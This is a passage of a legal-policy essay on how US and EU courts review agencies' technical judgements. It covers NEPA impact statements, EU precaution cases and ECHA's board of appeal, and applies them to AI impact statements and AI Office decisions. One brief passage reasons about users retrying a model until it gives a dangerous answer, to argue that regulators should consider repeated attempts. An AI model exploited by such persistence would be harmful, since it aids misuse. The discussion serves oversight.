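An appeals court held that, before approving the resort, the Forest Service needed a complete plan for reducing the harm and, if it could not properly assess the effect on the deer, a "worst case analysis". In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a unanimous Supreme Court rejected both requirements. An agency must discuss protective measures in enough detail for readers to judge how serious the harm is, but it need not adopt any. Justice Stevens wrote for the Court that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Under NEPA, the Forest Service could have approved the resort even if it expected to lose every deer. Stevens contrasted NEPA with statutes that do restrict what an agency may decide, including the highway law behind *Overton Park*.

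The Council on Environmental Quality required agencies to analyse the worst case until 1986, when it dropped the requirement. Critics had pointed out that anyone can make a worst case worse by adding another assumption. The new rule required an agency that lacked important information to summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the possible harm by generally accepted methods. The agency still had to describe remote but severe consequences.

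### Seven County: deference on scope and detail

After *Robertson*, courts could still send an inadequate statement back, and some did so often. In 2020 seven Utah counties sought approval for an 88-mile railway out of the Uinta Basin to carry crude oil that trucks had been hauling over mountain roads. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, held six public meetings, received more than 1,900 comments and approved the line in December 2021. The D.C. Circuit cancelled the approval because the board had not fully examined the extra oil drilling in Utah and the extra refining on the Gulf Coast.

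In the Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), all eight participating justices sided with the railway. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, held that an agency must study the project under review but not separate projects it might encourage, even if they are foreseeable. He also wrote that courts should defer to the agency on how far to trace indirect effects, which alternatives are feasible and how much detail to include. He applied the phrase "most deferential" to these fairly ordinary choices, although *Baltimore Gas* had used it for predictions at the frontiers of science.

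Kavanaugh added that a court need not overturn a project's approval because of a flawed statement unless there is reason to think the agency might have refused approval after further study. This will be hard for challengers to show, because they would have to say what an agency would have done with the results of a study it never carried out.

Justice Sotomayor and two colleagues reached the same result on narrower grounds. The board had estimated that the extra oil could add between 0.04 and 0.1 per cent to global greenhouse gas emissions, the upper figure being about Sweden's share. But railways must by law carry any lawful cargo on reasonable request, so the board could not have rejected the line because of what others would do with the oil. In Sotomayor's view, an agency need not study harm that it has no power to prevent, so its duty to study grows with its power. Her test is easier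 to defend than Kavanaugh's because it ties the study to choices the agency can make. Kavanaugh's test could leave a foreseeable harm unstudied even when the agency had the power to prevent it.

*Seven County* was another Supreme Court defeat for environmental plaintiffs. According to *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law*, an article in the Texas Law Review, they have lost all eighteen NEPA cases that the Court has decided, each time after winning in the court below.

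### Length, time and results

Kavanaugh complained that the railway's statement ran to more than 3,600 pages. Sotomayor counted a 600-page report, with the rest in appendices and replies to comments. Even 600 pages is not unusual. The Council on Environmental Quality (2020) examined statements from 2013 to 2018 and found the following:

| | Draft | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 575 pages | 661 pages |
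| Median length | 397 pages | 447 pages |
| Longest quarter | 621 pages or more | 748 pages or more |

The Council on Environmental Quality (2018) found that 1,161 statements from 2010 to 2017 took an average of 4.5 years, and a median of 3.6, from the notice of intent to the decision. Its *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) reports that the median time to the final statement had fallen to 2.2 years by 2024, 28 per cent less than in 2020. The later figure excludes the time between the final statement and the decision, so comparing the two medians exaggerates the improvement. How much reviews delay projects is disputed, and the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, says they are rarely the main cause of delay.

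It is much harder to say whether this work changes what agencies build. The council's reports measure how long the statements are and how many years they take, not their results. Statements grow by 86 pages on average between draft and final version, which suggests that agencies respond to comments, but an agency can add pages without changing the project. Individual cases are ambiguous too. The Forest Service ordered its staff to find ways to protect the deer at Sandy Butte, and local and federal bodies later signed an agreement on protective measures. But according to HistoryLink, the developers abandoned the resort in 1995 for financial and logistical reasons. Simple counts would also miss any project that an agency redesigned or dropped because it did not want to describe the harm in public.

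### New rules in 2025 and 2026

Congress had already tried to shorten the process. Since 2023, a statement may not normally exceed 150 pages, excluding appendices, and an agency has two years to finish it. A July 2025 law lets a project's sponsor pay 125 per cent of the cost of the review to get the statement within a year.

The council withdrew all of its government-wide NEPA regulations in April 2025 and later gave agencies until February 2026 to revise their own procedures. The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) notes that the withdrawal and *Seven County* together give individual agencies much more responsibility for how they apply NEPA. For instance, the council's regulations had required agencies to discuss serious opposing views. If an agency now adopts a weaker requirement, courts will also be more deferential to it.

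### Impact statements for algorithms

A company that releases an AI model needs no federal permit, so NEPA does not apply to the release. Proposals to borrow the impact statement began with governments' own use of software. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), an AI Now Institute report by Reisman and colleagues, proposed that public agencies assess their automated decision systems for bias and other harms, so that the people affected could judge whether the use was acceptable. Canada already has such a scheme, in which developers assess their own systems (Moss, Singh and colleagues, *Assembling Accountability, from the Ground Up*, 2021).

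Environmental impact statements rest on the assumption that a project will stay much the same after approval. That holds for a railway, but a developer may retrain an AI system, connect it to new tools or sell it for new uses. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) starts from these statements and argues that AI systems need documentation that changes as they do.

In *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the law professor Andrew Selbst (2021) examines how impact assessments would work inside companies. He identifies two goals. The first is to make a company consider social harm early and reduce it. The second is to leave a record of the company's decisions and reasons, so that outsiders can hold it to account and regulators can write better rules. Only the company has the information, so any scheme must give it some discretion and depend on its cooperation. Selbst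 expects the profit motive and the fear of lawsuits to hinder the first goal, at least in the short term. For example, a company's lawyers may not want staff to describe a danger in writing if a plaintiff could later read it.

The usual objection is therefore that assessments turn into paperwork. Selbst replies that the second goal does not depend on full compliance, and that documenting may help change a company's habits over time, so that it needs less policing. He also suggests collecting information at "pause points", stages of development when a company can readily hand it over.

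NEPA's history gives this reply some support. The AEC went from denying that it could consider anything but radiation to assessing a wide range of environmental effects at every plant. But it did so under a court order, after first adopting rules that let its licensing boards leave the statements unread. A duty to document may well create habits, though probably only if someone can enforce the duty until they form.

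Enforcing only the duty to produce an impact statement may not be enough, because *Robertson* allows an agency to do nothing in response to the evidence. Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, describe a community-based assessment of a computer-vision pilot in San José, California. They consider the most important question to be what an organisation does once it has the evidence.

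### When the developer writes the statement

The AEC let power companies submit environmental reports on their own plants, but its staff had to write a separate statement and, after *Calvert Cliffs*, its licensing boards had to check that statement. Since 2023, agencies have been able to let an applicant draft the statement, as long as they evaluate it independently and take responsibility for it. An AI impact statement would need the same division of labour. The developer would have to write the first version because it has the model and the test results. A public body, or an evaluator the developer does not pay, could then run separate tests and publish its own conclusions. If the two disagreed about a risk, readers should see both estimates, as they did for the deer.

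A developer would have to begin its impact statement before training. Like the owner of a finished reactor, a developer that has already spent a fortune on a model is likely to use the statement to justify going ahead. It would make sense to pause before a large training run, before staff start using the model and before its release, and to update the statement whenever the developer weakens a safeguard. Each version should compare real alternatives, such as releasing the model only to vetted users or not releasing it.

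Kavanaugh's rule on separate projects would let a developer leave much of the harm from AI models out of such a statement. That harm comes through other people, such as hackers or companies that build products on the models, and the developer could call everything they do a separate project. Sotomayor's test would work better. Unlike a railway, which cannot refuse to carry oil, a developer can turn customers away, add filters or keep the model to itself, so it would have to study the misuse that these steps could prevent. For rare catastrophes, the council's 1986 rule is a good one to copy, because the developer would have to discuss severe outcomes supported by credible evidence without having to imagine the worst possible one.

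Under a law like NEPA, a developer could report, thoroughly and honestly, that its model would help terrorists make a biological weapon, and still release the model the next day. If a federal agency finds that a project would wipe out a protected species, it has other statutes to obey, but the state laws on frontier AI set no maximum level of risk. To prevent dangerous releases, an AI impact statement would therefore need to be paired with a rule on how much risk is acceptable, or with a reviewer who could delay the release.

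## Antibiotics, pesticides and a white pigment: how EU courts review technical judgements

EU institutions that regulate feed additives, pesticides and chemicals have to decide how much risk is acceptable, whereas the US National Environmental Policy Act lets an agency approve a harmful project once it has studied the harm. Under the precautionary principle, the EU institutions may restrict a product before anyone has proved it harmful. The EU courts leave the level of acceptable risk to the institutions and concentrate on how they used the science. Companies usually bring their cases first to the General Court, formerly the Court of First Instance, and the loser can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

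### The Munich microscope

Around 1980 the Technical University of Munich imported a Japanese electron microscope for research in chemistry, biology and geology. German customs first let it in duty-free, then demanded DM 31,110 in duty. Scientific instruments were exempt only if nobody in the European Community made an equivalent, and in 1983 the Commission decided that a Philips microscope was equivalent.

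Germany's Federal Finance Court doubted that judges should review such decisions only for manifest errors or misuse of power, and it asked the Court of Justice whether the Commission's decision was valid. In *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991), the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission needs discretion to make complex technical evaluations, but held that this makes procedural guarantees "of even more fundamental importance". The institution must examine every relevant aspect of the case carefully and impartially, hear the person concerned and give adequate reasons. Otherwise a court can't check whether the institution had a proper basis for using its discretion.

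The Commission had failed on all three counts. It admitted that it always followed its group of experts, because it had no other information about the instruments. Yet nothing showed that the group knew enough about the university's fields of research, or had consulted anyone who did. The university knew best what its work required but had no chance to put its case to the group or comment on the group's recommendation. The Commission had also copied its reasons from an earlier decision, so the university could not tell whether the experts had made a mistake.

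The judges declared the decision invalid without ruling on which microscope was better. They also required a hearing that the Commission's procedure did not provide for. In *Vermont Yankee*, the US Supreme Court had forbidden judges to add procedures like this, though that case concerned a general rule, while the Munich case concerned a single applicant.

### An antibiotic in pig feed

Farmers had given the antibiotic virginiamycin to pigs and poultry for about 30 years to make them grow faster. It belongs to the streptogramins, a family of drugs that can also treat infections in people. Denmark banned it in feed after a national laboratory warned that bacteria could become resistant in animals and pass the resistance to humans. Danish doctors were not yet using streptogramins, so the laboratory acknowledged that there was no acute threat.

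The Commission consulted its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition, which concluded in July 1998 that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. The committee added that a full risk assessment would require figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to people. Days later Denmark submitted evidence of such transfer from an experiment on live rats, but the committee dismissed it as adding nothing new. That December the Council, which consists of national ministers, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics as growth promoters throughout the EU.

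Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, asked for the ban to be lifted while its case continued. The Court of First Instance (1999) refused because economic interests could not outweigh the need to protect public health. In 2002, the court upheld the ban in *Pfizer v Council*.

Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, sets out the judges' reasoning. The institutions did not need conclusive evidence that the risk was real, but they could not rely on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". They needed independent experts to assess, as thoroughly as the available data allowed, how likely the harm was and how serious it would be. It was then up to the institutions to decide how much risk society should accept.

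Pfizer complained that the Council had overruled its own scientific committee. The judges answered that the committee only gives advice, because its members have scientific legitimacy but "neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibilities". An institution may therefore disregard an opinion if it explains why, but its explanation must meet at least the same scientific standard as the opinion.

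The Council met this standard partly by drawing a different conclusion from the committee's own analysis. It also had three scientific studies linking virginiamycin in feed to resistance in humans. None was conclusive, but because resistance is virtually irreversible, the Council could act to protect a drug that doctors hardly used yet. Pfizer pointed out that the resistant bacteria infected only people with weak immune systems. The judges considered protecting those patients a legitimate aim.

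They were more lenient about the rat study. They held that the institutions may normally withdraw an authorisation only after getting the committee's opinion on the relevant science, and that the committee's brief dismissal of the study did not count as an opinion because it gave no reasons. But they allowed exceptions, and found that the earlier opinion, the Danish data and Pfizer's own comments had given the institutions enough information. The ban also stood in a companion case brought by Alpharma, which made another of the banned antibiotics, even though the committee had given no opinion on that drug at all. Since the exception applied in both cases, it seems fairly broad.

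Paskalev (2012), in *Taking Reasoning Seriously*, regards *Pfizer* as a model for judges who are not scientists. On this reading, the judges in *Pfizer* checked whether the evidence could support the Council's conclusion without deciding whether the conclusion was true. In *FEDESA*, an earlier case about hormones in livestock, the Court of Justice had inferred from the countries' disagreement that the evidence was inconclusive, and then let the Council decide as it liked.

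Paskalev also explains why a regulator might reasonably depart from good scientific advice. A careful scientist presumes there is no effect until someone demonstrates one, but a regulator may have to act before then. The committee's statement that it lacked the figures for a full assessment was scientifically sound, but it left open what the Council should do in the meantime.

### Approving a chemical despite the experts' doubts

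The institutions have less freedom when they use uncertainty to justify an approval. Krajewski's *On crosswords and jigsaw puzzles* describes a 2023 Court of Justice ruling on chromium trioxide, a hazardous chemical that companies may use only with the Commission's permission. The Commission accepted that the proposed uses were not adequately controlled, but authorised them because it thought the social and economic benefits outweighed the risk.

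The European Parliament sued, arguing that the applicant's data were unreliable and that nobody can weigh benefits against a risk of unknown size. The Court agreed, because the European Chemicals Agency's risk committee had acknowledged too many gaps in the data for the Commission to conclude that the benefits outweighed the risk. The Commission had also failed to establish that no suitable alternative existed.

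The Council could ban virginiamycin without knowing how large the risk was, but the Commission could not approve chromium trioxide without knowing this. Much of the difference comes from the chemicals law, which allowed approval only if the benefits outweighed the risks.

### Bees and two kinds of pesticide

In 2013 the Commission restricted three neonicotinoid insecticides and a fourth insecticide, fipronil, to protect bees. It banned the neonicotinoids on crops that attract bees, such as maize, oilseed rape and sunflower. Exceptions included use in greenhouses and treatment after flowering.

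Bayer and Syngenta challenged the restrictions on neonicotinoids, and BASF challenged those on fipronil. On 17 May 2018, the General Court upheld the neonicotinoid restrictions in *Bayer CropScience* but annulled most of the fipronil restrictions in *BASF Agro* (General Court of the European Union, *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions introduced at EU*, 2018). The judges repeated that the institutions need not wait "until the reality and seriousness of those risks become fully apparent", as quoted in Agri-Pulse's *European court backs neonicotinoid restrictions*. Syngenta had also sought at least €367.9 million in compensation, EUbusiness reports, but received none. Bayer lost its appeal in 2021.

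The fipronil restrictions failed in court because the Commission had not assessed their impact beforehand. In 2000 it had published a Communication on the precautionary principle, which calls for examining the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. Paskalev sees the Communication as a method that the Commission committed itself to and that courts could hold it to. This view fits *BASF Agro* much better than *Pfizer*, because the Communication appeared more than a year after the antibiotic ban.

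Bayer and Syngenta had made the same complaint about the neonicotinoids. The judges rejected it because the Communication prescribes no particular format and they were satisfied that the Commission had informed itself about the likely effects of its decision. An institution can therefore meet this duty without a formal report or precise figures, but it must make some assessment of the likely effects.

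BASF's victory had little practical effect. Agri-Pulse reports that growers would notice no difference, because the company had decided not to renew fipronil's registration as a seed treatment. The ban on selling treated seeds also stayed in force. Agence Europe's *General Court stresses principle of precaution to justify restrictions* explains that BASF could not challenge this ban because it did not sell such seeds itself, so the ban did not concern it directly enough.

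Lawyers disagree about how much evidence the precautionary principle requires. The legal scholar Giulia Claudia Leonelli, whom Krajewski quotes, thinks that "solid and convincing evidence" is enough if it raises reasonable doubt about a pesticide's safety, and that courts should not set a minimum level of risk or certainty. In *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, Leonelli also treats the principle as a limit on the institutions' discretion. Krajewski replies that "solid" already implies some minimum, and that judges need a way to tell plausible scientific claims from implausible ones. This is hard to dispute, since judges could not otherwise enforce the ban on hypothetical risks in *Pfizer*.

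### The white pigment

Titanium dioxide makes paint, medicines and toys white. In 2016 a French agency proposed that the EU classify it as a presumed human carcinogen when people inhale it. The European Chemicals Agency's risk committee agreed by consensus in 2017 on a milder category, suspected carcinogen, and the Commission adopted that classification for powders with enough fine particles. In *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (General Court of the European Union, 2022), manufacturers and users challenged the classification, and the governments of France, Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands supported the Commission.

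The committee had relied heavily on the Heinrich study, in which rats breathed titanium dioxide dust. Rats that inhale very large amounts of fine dust can develop tumours because their lungs no longer clear it. Such tumours are weak evidence about the substance itself, so the committee had to estimate how full of dust the rats' lungs were.

To estimate the volume of dust in the lungs, the committee divided the dust's mass by the density of individual particles. But the particles clump together, and the gaps inside a clump make it less dense. If a clump is half as dense as a single particle, the same mass fills twice the volume. The committee may therefore have underestimated the overload and trusted a study that it should have discounted.

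The judges annulled the classification on two grounds, according to the General Court of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022). They held that the Commission had made a manifest error about the study's reliability. They also held that the law covers only substances with an "intrinsic property" of causing cancer, which excludes a danger from too much dust in the lungs.

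France and the Commission appealed, arguing that the judges had exceeded the limits of judicial review (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025, *European Court of Justice Upholds Decision Annulling Harmonized Classification and Labeling*). Advocate General Ćapeta advised the Court of Justice to overturn the annulment (Mondaq, *Titanium dioxide the Court of Justice upholds the annulment of TiO₂ classification*).

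On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice agreed with part of the criticism but still upheld the annulment. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium* (2025) explains that the lower court should not have decided for itself whether the density figure was appropriate, because that required a scientific assessment. But the lower court was entitled to find that the committee had not considered all the relevant factors when it assessed the study, since it had overlooked the clumping.

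The appellants also argued that the committee had weighed many studies together, so a fault in one should not matter. According to Chambers' *Titanium dioxide General Court strikes down classification as human carcinogen*, the Court answered that a study can be decisive even if it is not the only one. The Court did not rule on what counts as an intrinsic property. pinfa's *Classification of TiO2 powder annulled* points out that the question matters for other minerals, such as talc, that regulators might classify because of their small particles.

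Bailleux criticises the Court of Justice for relying on conceptual distinctions that reveal its reluctance to review scientific assessments for manifest error. The distinction between a wrong density and an overlooked factor affects what the committee can do next, although it is thin, because judges would not know that clumping was relevant unless they already believed that it affected the density. If the General Court had settled the density, the committee would have had to accept that figure. Under the appeal ruling, the committee can study the clumping and defend the old figure, provided it explains why. White did much the same in *State Farm*, when he told NHTSA to address drivers' inertia but did not decide how many people would wear automatic belts.

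### Compared with the American cases

Krajewski explains that when a company challenges an EU scientific assessment, judges look for a comprehensible link between the findings and the conclusion, and expect the company to show how any error would change the result. In a case about bisphenol A, an ingredient in plastics, the General Court said it would intervene only if the European Chemicals Agency had wrongly ignored a reliable study that would have made its final decision implausible. The challenger lost, and complained on appeal that nobody could meet this standard of proof. The titanium dioxide companies did better because they found a fault in the study on which everything else depended.

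In *State Farm*, the insurers did not have to prove that NHTSA would have kept its rule if it had considered airbags, so the American courts were easier on challengers in this respect. Both systems judge a decision on the information available when the institution made it, as the headnotes to *Alpharma* on the legal database Lexploria confirm.

*Pfizer* is closest to *Ethyl*, in which Judge Wright let the EPA rely on inconclusive studies but not on guesswork. However, Wright based his ruling on the words "will endanger" in the Clean Air Act, and OSHA lost its benzene case under a different statute. In EU law, precaution is a general principle, so it can support a health measure even if the legislation doesn't mention it. But an institution that rejects its own experts' advice faces a stricter test under *Pfizer* than under *Baltimore Gas*.

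*BASF Agro* is much closer to *Michigan v. EPA* than to the asbestos case, although the regulators in *BASF Agro* and the asbestos case both lost for neglecting the consequences of a restriction. The Fifth Circuit wanted the EPA to work through the alternatives from the mildest to the harshest and estimate the cost of each, whereas the EU judges wanted only some prior assessment of the effects.

Judges in the United States and the EU have sometimes substituted their own scientific judgement for that of experts. The Fifth Circuit did so in *Gulf South* when it decided that a study of 240 rats was too small, and no higher court corrected it. The General Court did so when it reviewed an assessment of the density of titanium dioxide, but the Court of Justice held that it had exceeded the limits of judicial review.

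Krajewski doubts that closer review by generalist judges would help much. He compares their position to assembling a jigsaw from the shapes of the pieces, without seeing the picture. They can notice that two pieces don't fit, but they lack the skills, hard to put into words, that experienced scientists partly rely on to judge a study. Judges could appoint their own experts, but would then need a way to judge those experts. Some EU agencies have instead tried boards of appeal that include scientists.

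Krajewski also points out that EU judges mainly see evidence from industry, because strict rules on who may sue keep most other people out. This weakens the argument for intensive review. Examining the science more closely may make decisions more accurate, but if nearly all the errors brought before the judges are ones that hurt companies, it will also make protective measures easier to annul. He would prefer to open up the process outside the courts, through greater transparency and wider participation.

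### When the AI Office disagrees with its scientific panel

Krajewski expects AI regulation to bring the same difficulties to the EU courts. The Commission's AI Office has a scientific panel that can warn it of systemic risks. An early dispute might concern a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. The panel reports that it sees no immediate danger and that nobody can estimate the risk properly without larger trials. The Commission restricts the model anyway, and the developer sues.

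Under *Pfizer* the Commission could do this, but it would have to state what risk it considered unacceptable, give its evidence, and answer the panel at the panel's own scientific level. A fresh analysis of the panel's data might be enough, especially if it identified a danger that the panel had treated as unproven, but a paragraph about public concern would not. If the developer was about to let people download the model, the Commission could add that nobody can recall the copies, much as antibiotic resistance is hard to reverse.

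The Munich case would require the Commission to show the developer the important evidence and hear its reply before deciding. It would also give the developer a reason to check who had advised the Commission. A group with many machine-learning researchers but nobody who had worked with dangerous pathogens might be no better qualified than the experts who compared the microscopes. After *BASF Agro*, the Commission would be wise to estimate, even if only roughly, the harm the restriction would do, including any medical research it might interrupt.

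The titanium dioxide ruling would matter if the Commission's decision rested on one test. Suppose the Commission took no action against the model because it gave a dangerous answer in only 10 per cent of trials. A determined user can ask repeatedly, and if each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one dangerous answer in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. A court could annul a decision that ignored repeated attempts. It should not itself decide how many attempts to assume, because that depends on how attackers behave and how quickly the developer would notice them.

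If the AI Office used another AI system to grade the answers, the Office's reasons would have to cover that system too. *Reasoned A(I)dministration* concludes that the EU duty to give reasons is a useful starting point when public bodies rely on AI, but that the duty leaves several aspects unclear.

It would be harder to challenge the Commission for leaving the model alone. The chromium trioxide ruling suggests that the Commission may not rely on data that its own experts consider too weak, but AI developers, unlike the chemical companies in that case, do not need its permission. If the Commission took no action after a warning from the panel, there might be no decision to annul. Even if there was one, members of the public would struggle to show that it concerned them directly. The Parliament or a national government would not have to show this, so a case would probably depend on one of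 them being willing to sue.

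## Boards of appeal in EU agencies: technical experts as reviewers

EU judges review agencies' complex scientific assessments only for manifest errors, partly because they are not scientists. Several EU agencies have a board of appeal that companies must use before going to court, and some of these boards include technical experts. The board at the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) examines the agency's science much more closely than the courts do.

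### How the chemicals board works

Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, companies must register the substances they make or import and supply safety data. ECHA can refuse an incomplete registration, make companies share data or order further tests. The company that receives such a decision has three months to appeal. Anyone else can appeal only if the decision concerns them directly and individually, as Führ, Schenten and colleagues explain in *Advancing REACH* (2021), a study for Germany's environment agency. Campaign groups and others with an interest in the result may intervene only to support one side.

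Three members decide each appeal by majority vote. Under rules from the European Commission (2007), the chair must be legally qualified. At least one member must be technically qualified, with a degree and substantial professional experience of assessing or managing chemical risks. In 2019 the board had two lawyers and one technical member, according to Fasey and Bolzonello (2019), so the lawyers could outvote the technical member.

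An appeal automatically suspends ECHA's decision, and the agency has 30 days to correct it. If the appeal succeeds, the board can cancel the decision, send it back or use any of ECHA's powers to take a new one, whereas EU courts can normally only annul a decision. When the board sends a case back, ECHA must follow the board's reasoning unless the circumstances change.

### The benpat appeal

Benpat is a chemical that slows the ageing of rubber in tyres and pipes. Companies had registered it for between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes a year, and regulators suspected that it was toxic, persisted in the environment and built up in living things. German officials drafted an order for more tests, the companies commented, and in June 2015 a committee of experts from the EU's member states approved the order unanimously. ECHA issued it that October.

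The order required the companies to measure how fast benpat breaks down in surface water and to identify its metabolites, the substances it breaks down into. If that test did not settle whether benpat persists, they had to run a similar one in sediment. Two of the companies appealed.

The board agreed that ECHA had good reason to investigate further, but it found a problem with the water test described in the international guideline. Identifying the main metabolites can take a concentration above 100 micrograms per litre, and sometimes above 1,000, but Benpat dissolves only up to 45. Neither ECHA nor the companies could name a method that would work at that concentration. ECHA replied that the companies should at least try, but the board thought this made them responsible for designing a study that ECHA had not shown to be workable. The board kept the water test and cancelled the duty to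 identify the metabolites. The companies still had to make all reasonable efforts to find them, and to record those efforts.

The board cancelled the sediment test too, but for a different reason. Benpat sticks to sediment and probably forms residues that chemists cannot extract, so if it disappears from the samples, it may have broken down or may still be there, bound to the sediment. ECHA and the German officials conceded at the hearing that there was no generally accepted way to account for such residues. The board said that ECHA could order the test later if new results showed that it would be useful.

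Germany sued, arguing that the board should have checked only for procedural mistakes or, at most, manifest errors. The EU General Court disagreed in *Germany v ECHA* (2019), reasoning that the EU had put technically qualified people on the board so that it could assess complex science itself. The board could therefore look for any error that the companies' arguments revealed.

The judges then reviewed the board's decision under their own, more lenient standard, which looks for manifest error. Germany argued that the guideline dated from 2004, that detection methods had improved since, and that its scientists assumed the test would work at about half the usual concentration. The court held that an assumption cannot prove a manifest error. Every country's experts had thought the sediment test had a real chance of working, but that did not help Germany either.

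If the companies could have gone straight to court, they would have had to show that ECHA and the experts were manifestly wrong. Because the board ruled first, Germany had to show that the board was manifestly wrong. An expert board adds a closer check but also changes whose scientific judgement the court defers to. Germany won only on the minor point that the board should not have ordered ECHA to delete a remark about benpat building up in living things, because the order for tests did not depend on that remark.

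Germany also warned that regulators would be unable to test substances that are hard to study. The General Court held that ECHA must show a potential risk, a need to clarify it, and a realistic likelihood that the information would lead to better protection. That is a sensible limit on expensive tests, particularly those on animals. But neither the board nor the court said how likely better protection must be to count as "realistic". ECHA wanted the second test because benpat tends to stick to sediment, and it lost the test for the same reason.

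### Reviewing without starting again

In *BASF Grenzach v ECHA*, decided the same day, a company complained that the board had done too little. BASF Grenzach made triclosan, an antibacterial used in cosmetics. ECHA had ordered a persistence test, a study of brain development and reproduction in rats, and a test of sexual development in fish. The board upheld all three and cancelled only a request for information on triclosan's effects on the heart and blood vessels.

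BASF Grenzach wanted ECHA's board of appeal to assess the science afresh, using the latest data, but the EU General Court (2019) held that the board does not have to. A company must identify errors in ECHA's assessment, not just argue that the result should have been different. The boards at the EU's trade mark office do decide cases afresh, but the court thought that doing so at ECHA would bypass the national experts and prolong the suspension of tests that regulators needed.

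Suspensions were already long. The board took two years to decide the triclosan case and extended the deadline for the results from September 2016 to December 2018. In the benpat case, it took 20 months and moved the deadline for the water test from April 2018 to March 2020.

Führ and colleagues point out that these rules make the decisions with the most scientific support the easiest to delay. When all the national experts agree on a test, ECHA takes the decision and an appeal automatically suspends it. When they disagree, the European Commission decides, and a company that sues has to ask the court for a suspension. The courts had refused every such request in the study. Führ and colleagues propose letting the board choose when to suspend a decision, as the boards for energy, aviation safety and banking already do. The study's sponsor belongs to the government that lost the benpat case,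 but the inconsistency is plain from the rules themselves.

### Aquind and the energy regulator

The Agency for the Cooperation of Energy Regulators (ACER) also has a board of appeal, which for a time chose to review ACER's decisions much as a court would. Aquind, a British company, wanted an exemption from some EU energy rules for an electricity cable it planned between England and France. ACER refused in June 2018. The board upheld the refusal four months later, saying that the assessment was complex and that the board would look only for a manifest error.

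In *Aquind v ACER*, the EU General Court (2020) annulled the board's decision, holding that the board had been wrong to limit its review in this way. ACER appealed, and in March 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the General Court's judgment. A board with the expertise to check an agency's technical reasoning must therefore use that expertise.

Aquind gained little from this victory. The General Court later rejected another lawsuit over the exemption, and the company appealed again, according to MLex's *Aquind appeals ACER’s interconnector exemption refusal to EU's top court*.

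ACER's board can hear challenges only to the agency's individual decisions, not to its general rules, under two General Court judgments from June 2025 analysed in *Judicial Protection in the EU Energy Market* (Burelli, 2026). Companies have to challenge the general rules directly in court, where it is harder for them to get a hearing.

### The filter on further appeals

A company that loses before a board can go to the General Court, but if it loses there too, it has little chance of being heard by the Court of Justice. Since May 2019, the Court of Justice must first agree to hear such an appeal, and it does so only if the appeal raises an issue that is significant for the unity, consistency or development of EU law.

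The European Parliament and Council (2019) explained that a board and the General Court had already considered these cases, and that many of the appeals were plainly hopeless. The filter first covered the agencies for chemicals, trade marks, plant varieties and aviation safety. In September 2024 the EU extended it to other agencies whose boards already existed in 2019, including ACER. Garden Court North's *European Court of Justice allows first ever appeal via new filtering mechanism* describes it as rare for an appeal to pass the filter.

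A dispute about a test method is unlikely to meet that standard. The General Court checks the science only for manifest errors, so the board's scientific assessment is usually final.

### Caseload and results

ECHA's board receives about 20 appeals a year, far fewer than people expected when REACH began. Führ and colleagues give the status of all 170 cases between 2009 and June 2020:

| Outcome | Share of cases |
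|---|---|
| Withdrawn, often after ECHA corrected its decision | 35% |
| Appeal upheld | 22% |
| Appeal dismissed | 20% |
| Still pending | 22% |

Companies thus won slightly more than half of the appeals that the board decided. This doesn't mean that half of ECHA's decisions are wrong, because companies appeal only a few and presumably choose the weakest. But the withdrawals suggest that the prospect of expert review leads ECHA to correct some mistakes itself.

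Cases closed in 2016 took 18 months on average, and those closed in 2018 took 15. More recent cases can be just as slow. In May 2026 the board ruled for the chemicals company LANXESS in an appeal from 2024, according to Freyr Solutions' *European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) Board of Appeal Upholds Appeal* (2026). It found that the provision ECHA had cited gave the agency no power to order a study of harm to the developing nervous system, a point of law that a court could have decided as well.

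### Independence and resources

The board is part of the agency it reviews. ECHA's management board appoints its members from a list the Commission draws up, and appraises them annually. ECHA's secretariat, whose decisions the board reviews, hires and pays the supporting staff. Führ and colleagues worry that staff who hope for promotion elsewhere in ECHA may hesitate to help prove it wrong. A 2016 reform gave the chair more control over these staff, but they still come under ECHA's executive director. The companies' success rate is some evidence that the board is willing to rule against the agency.

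The board's small size is a more serious weakness. Commission officials called it "a vulnerable body" because so much depends on three people. In 2018 ECHA reported that nine staff worked in the board's registry, five of them lawyers, and that only four directly supported work on appeals. When two of the three members had to be replaced around 2021, the board relied heavily on its substitute members, according to ECHA's *Annual report from the Chairman of the Board of Appeal* (2021).

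Germany argued in the benpat case that one technical member could not master thousands of pages of data. The General Court replied that the board only has to test the arguments put to it, which is far less work than evaluating a chemical. That answer is convincing for benpat, where the main objection depended on two numbers in a guideline, but less so for a dispute about how to weigh dozens of studies.

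ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a gradual change to an ad hoc board, whose three main members will not be ECHA staff. This should make them less dependent on the agency. But members who work on appeals only occasionally may rely more on the registry, and their other jobs could create conflicts of interest.

### A board for AI decisions

The AI Act does not provide for a board of appeal, so a developer that objects to a Commission decision must go straight to the General Court. The judges can change the amount of a fine, but they would normally review a complex assessment of a model only for manifest error. The decision would stay in force unless the judges suspended it.

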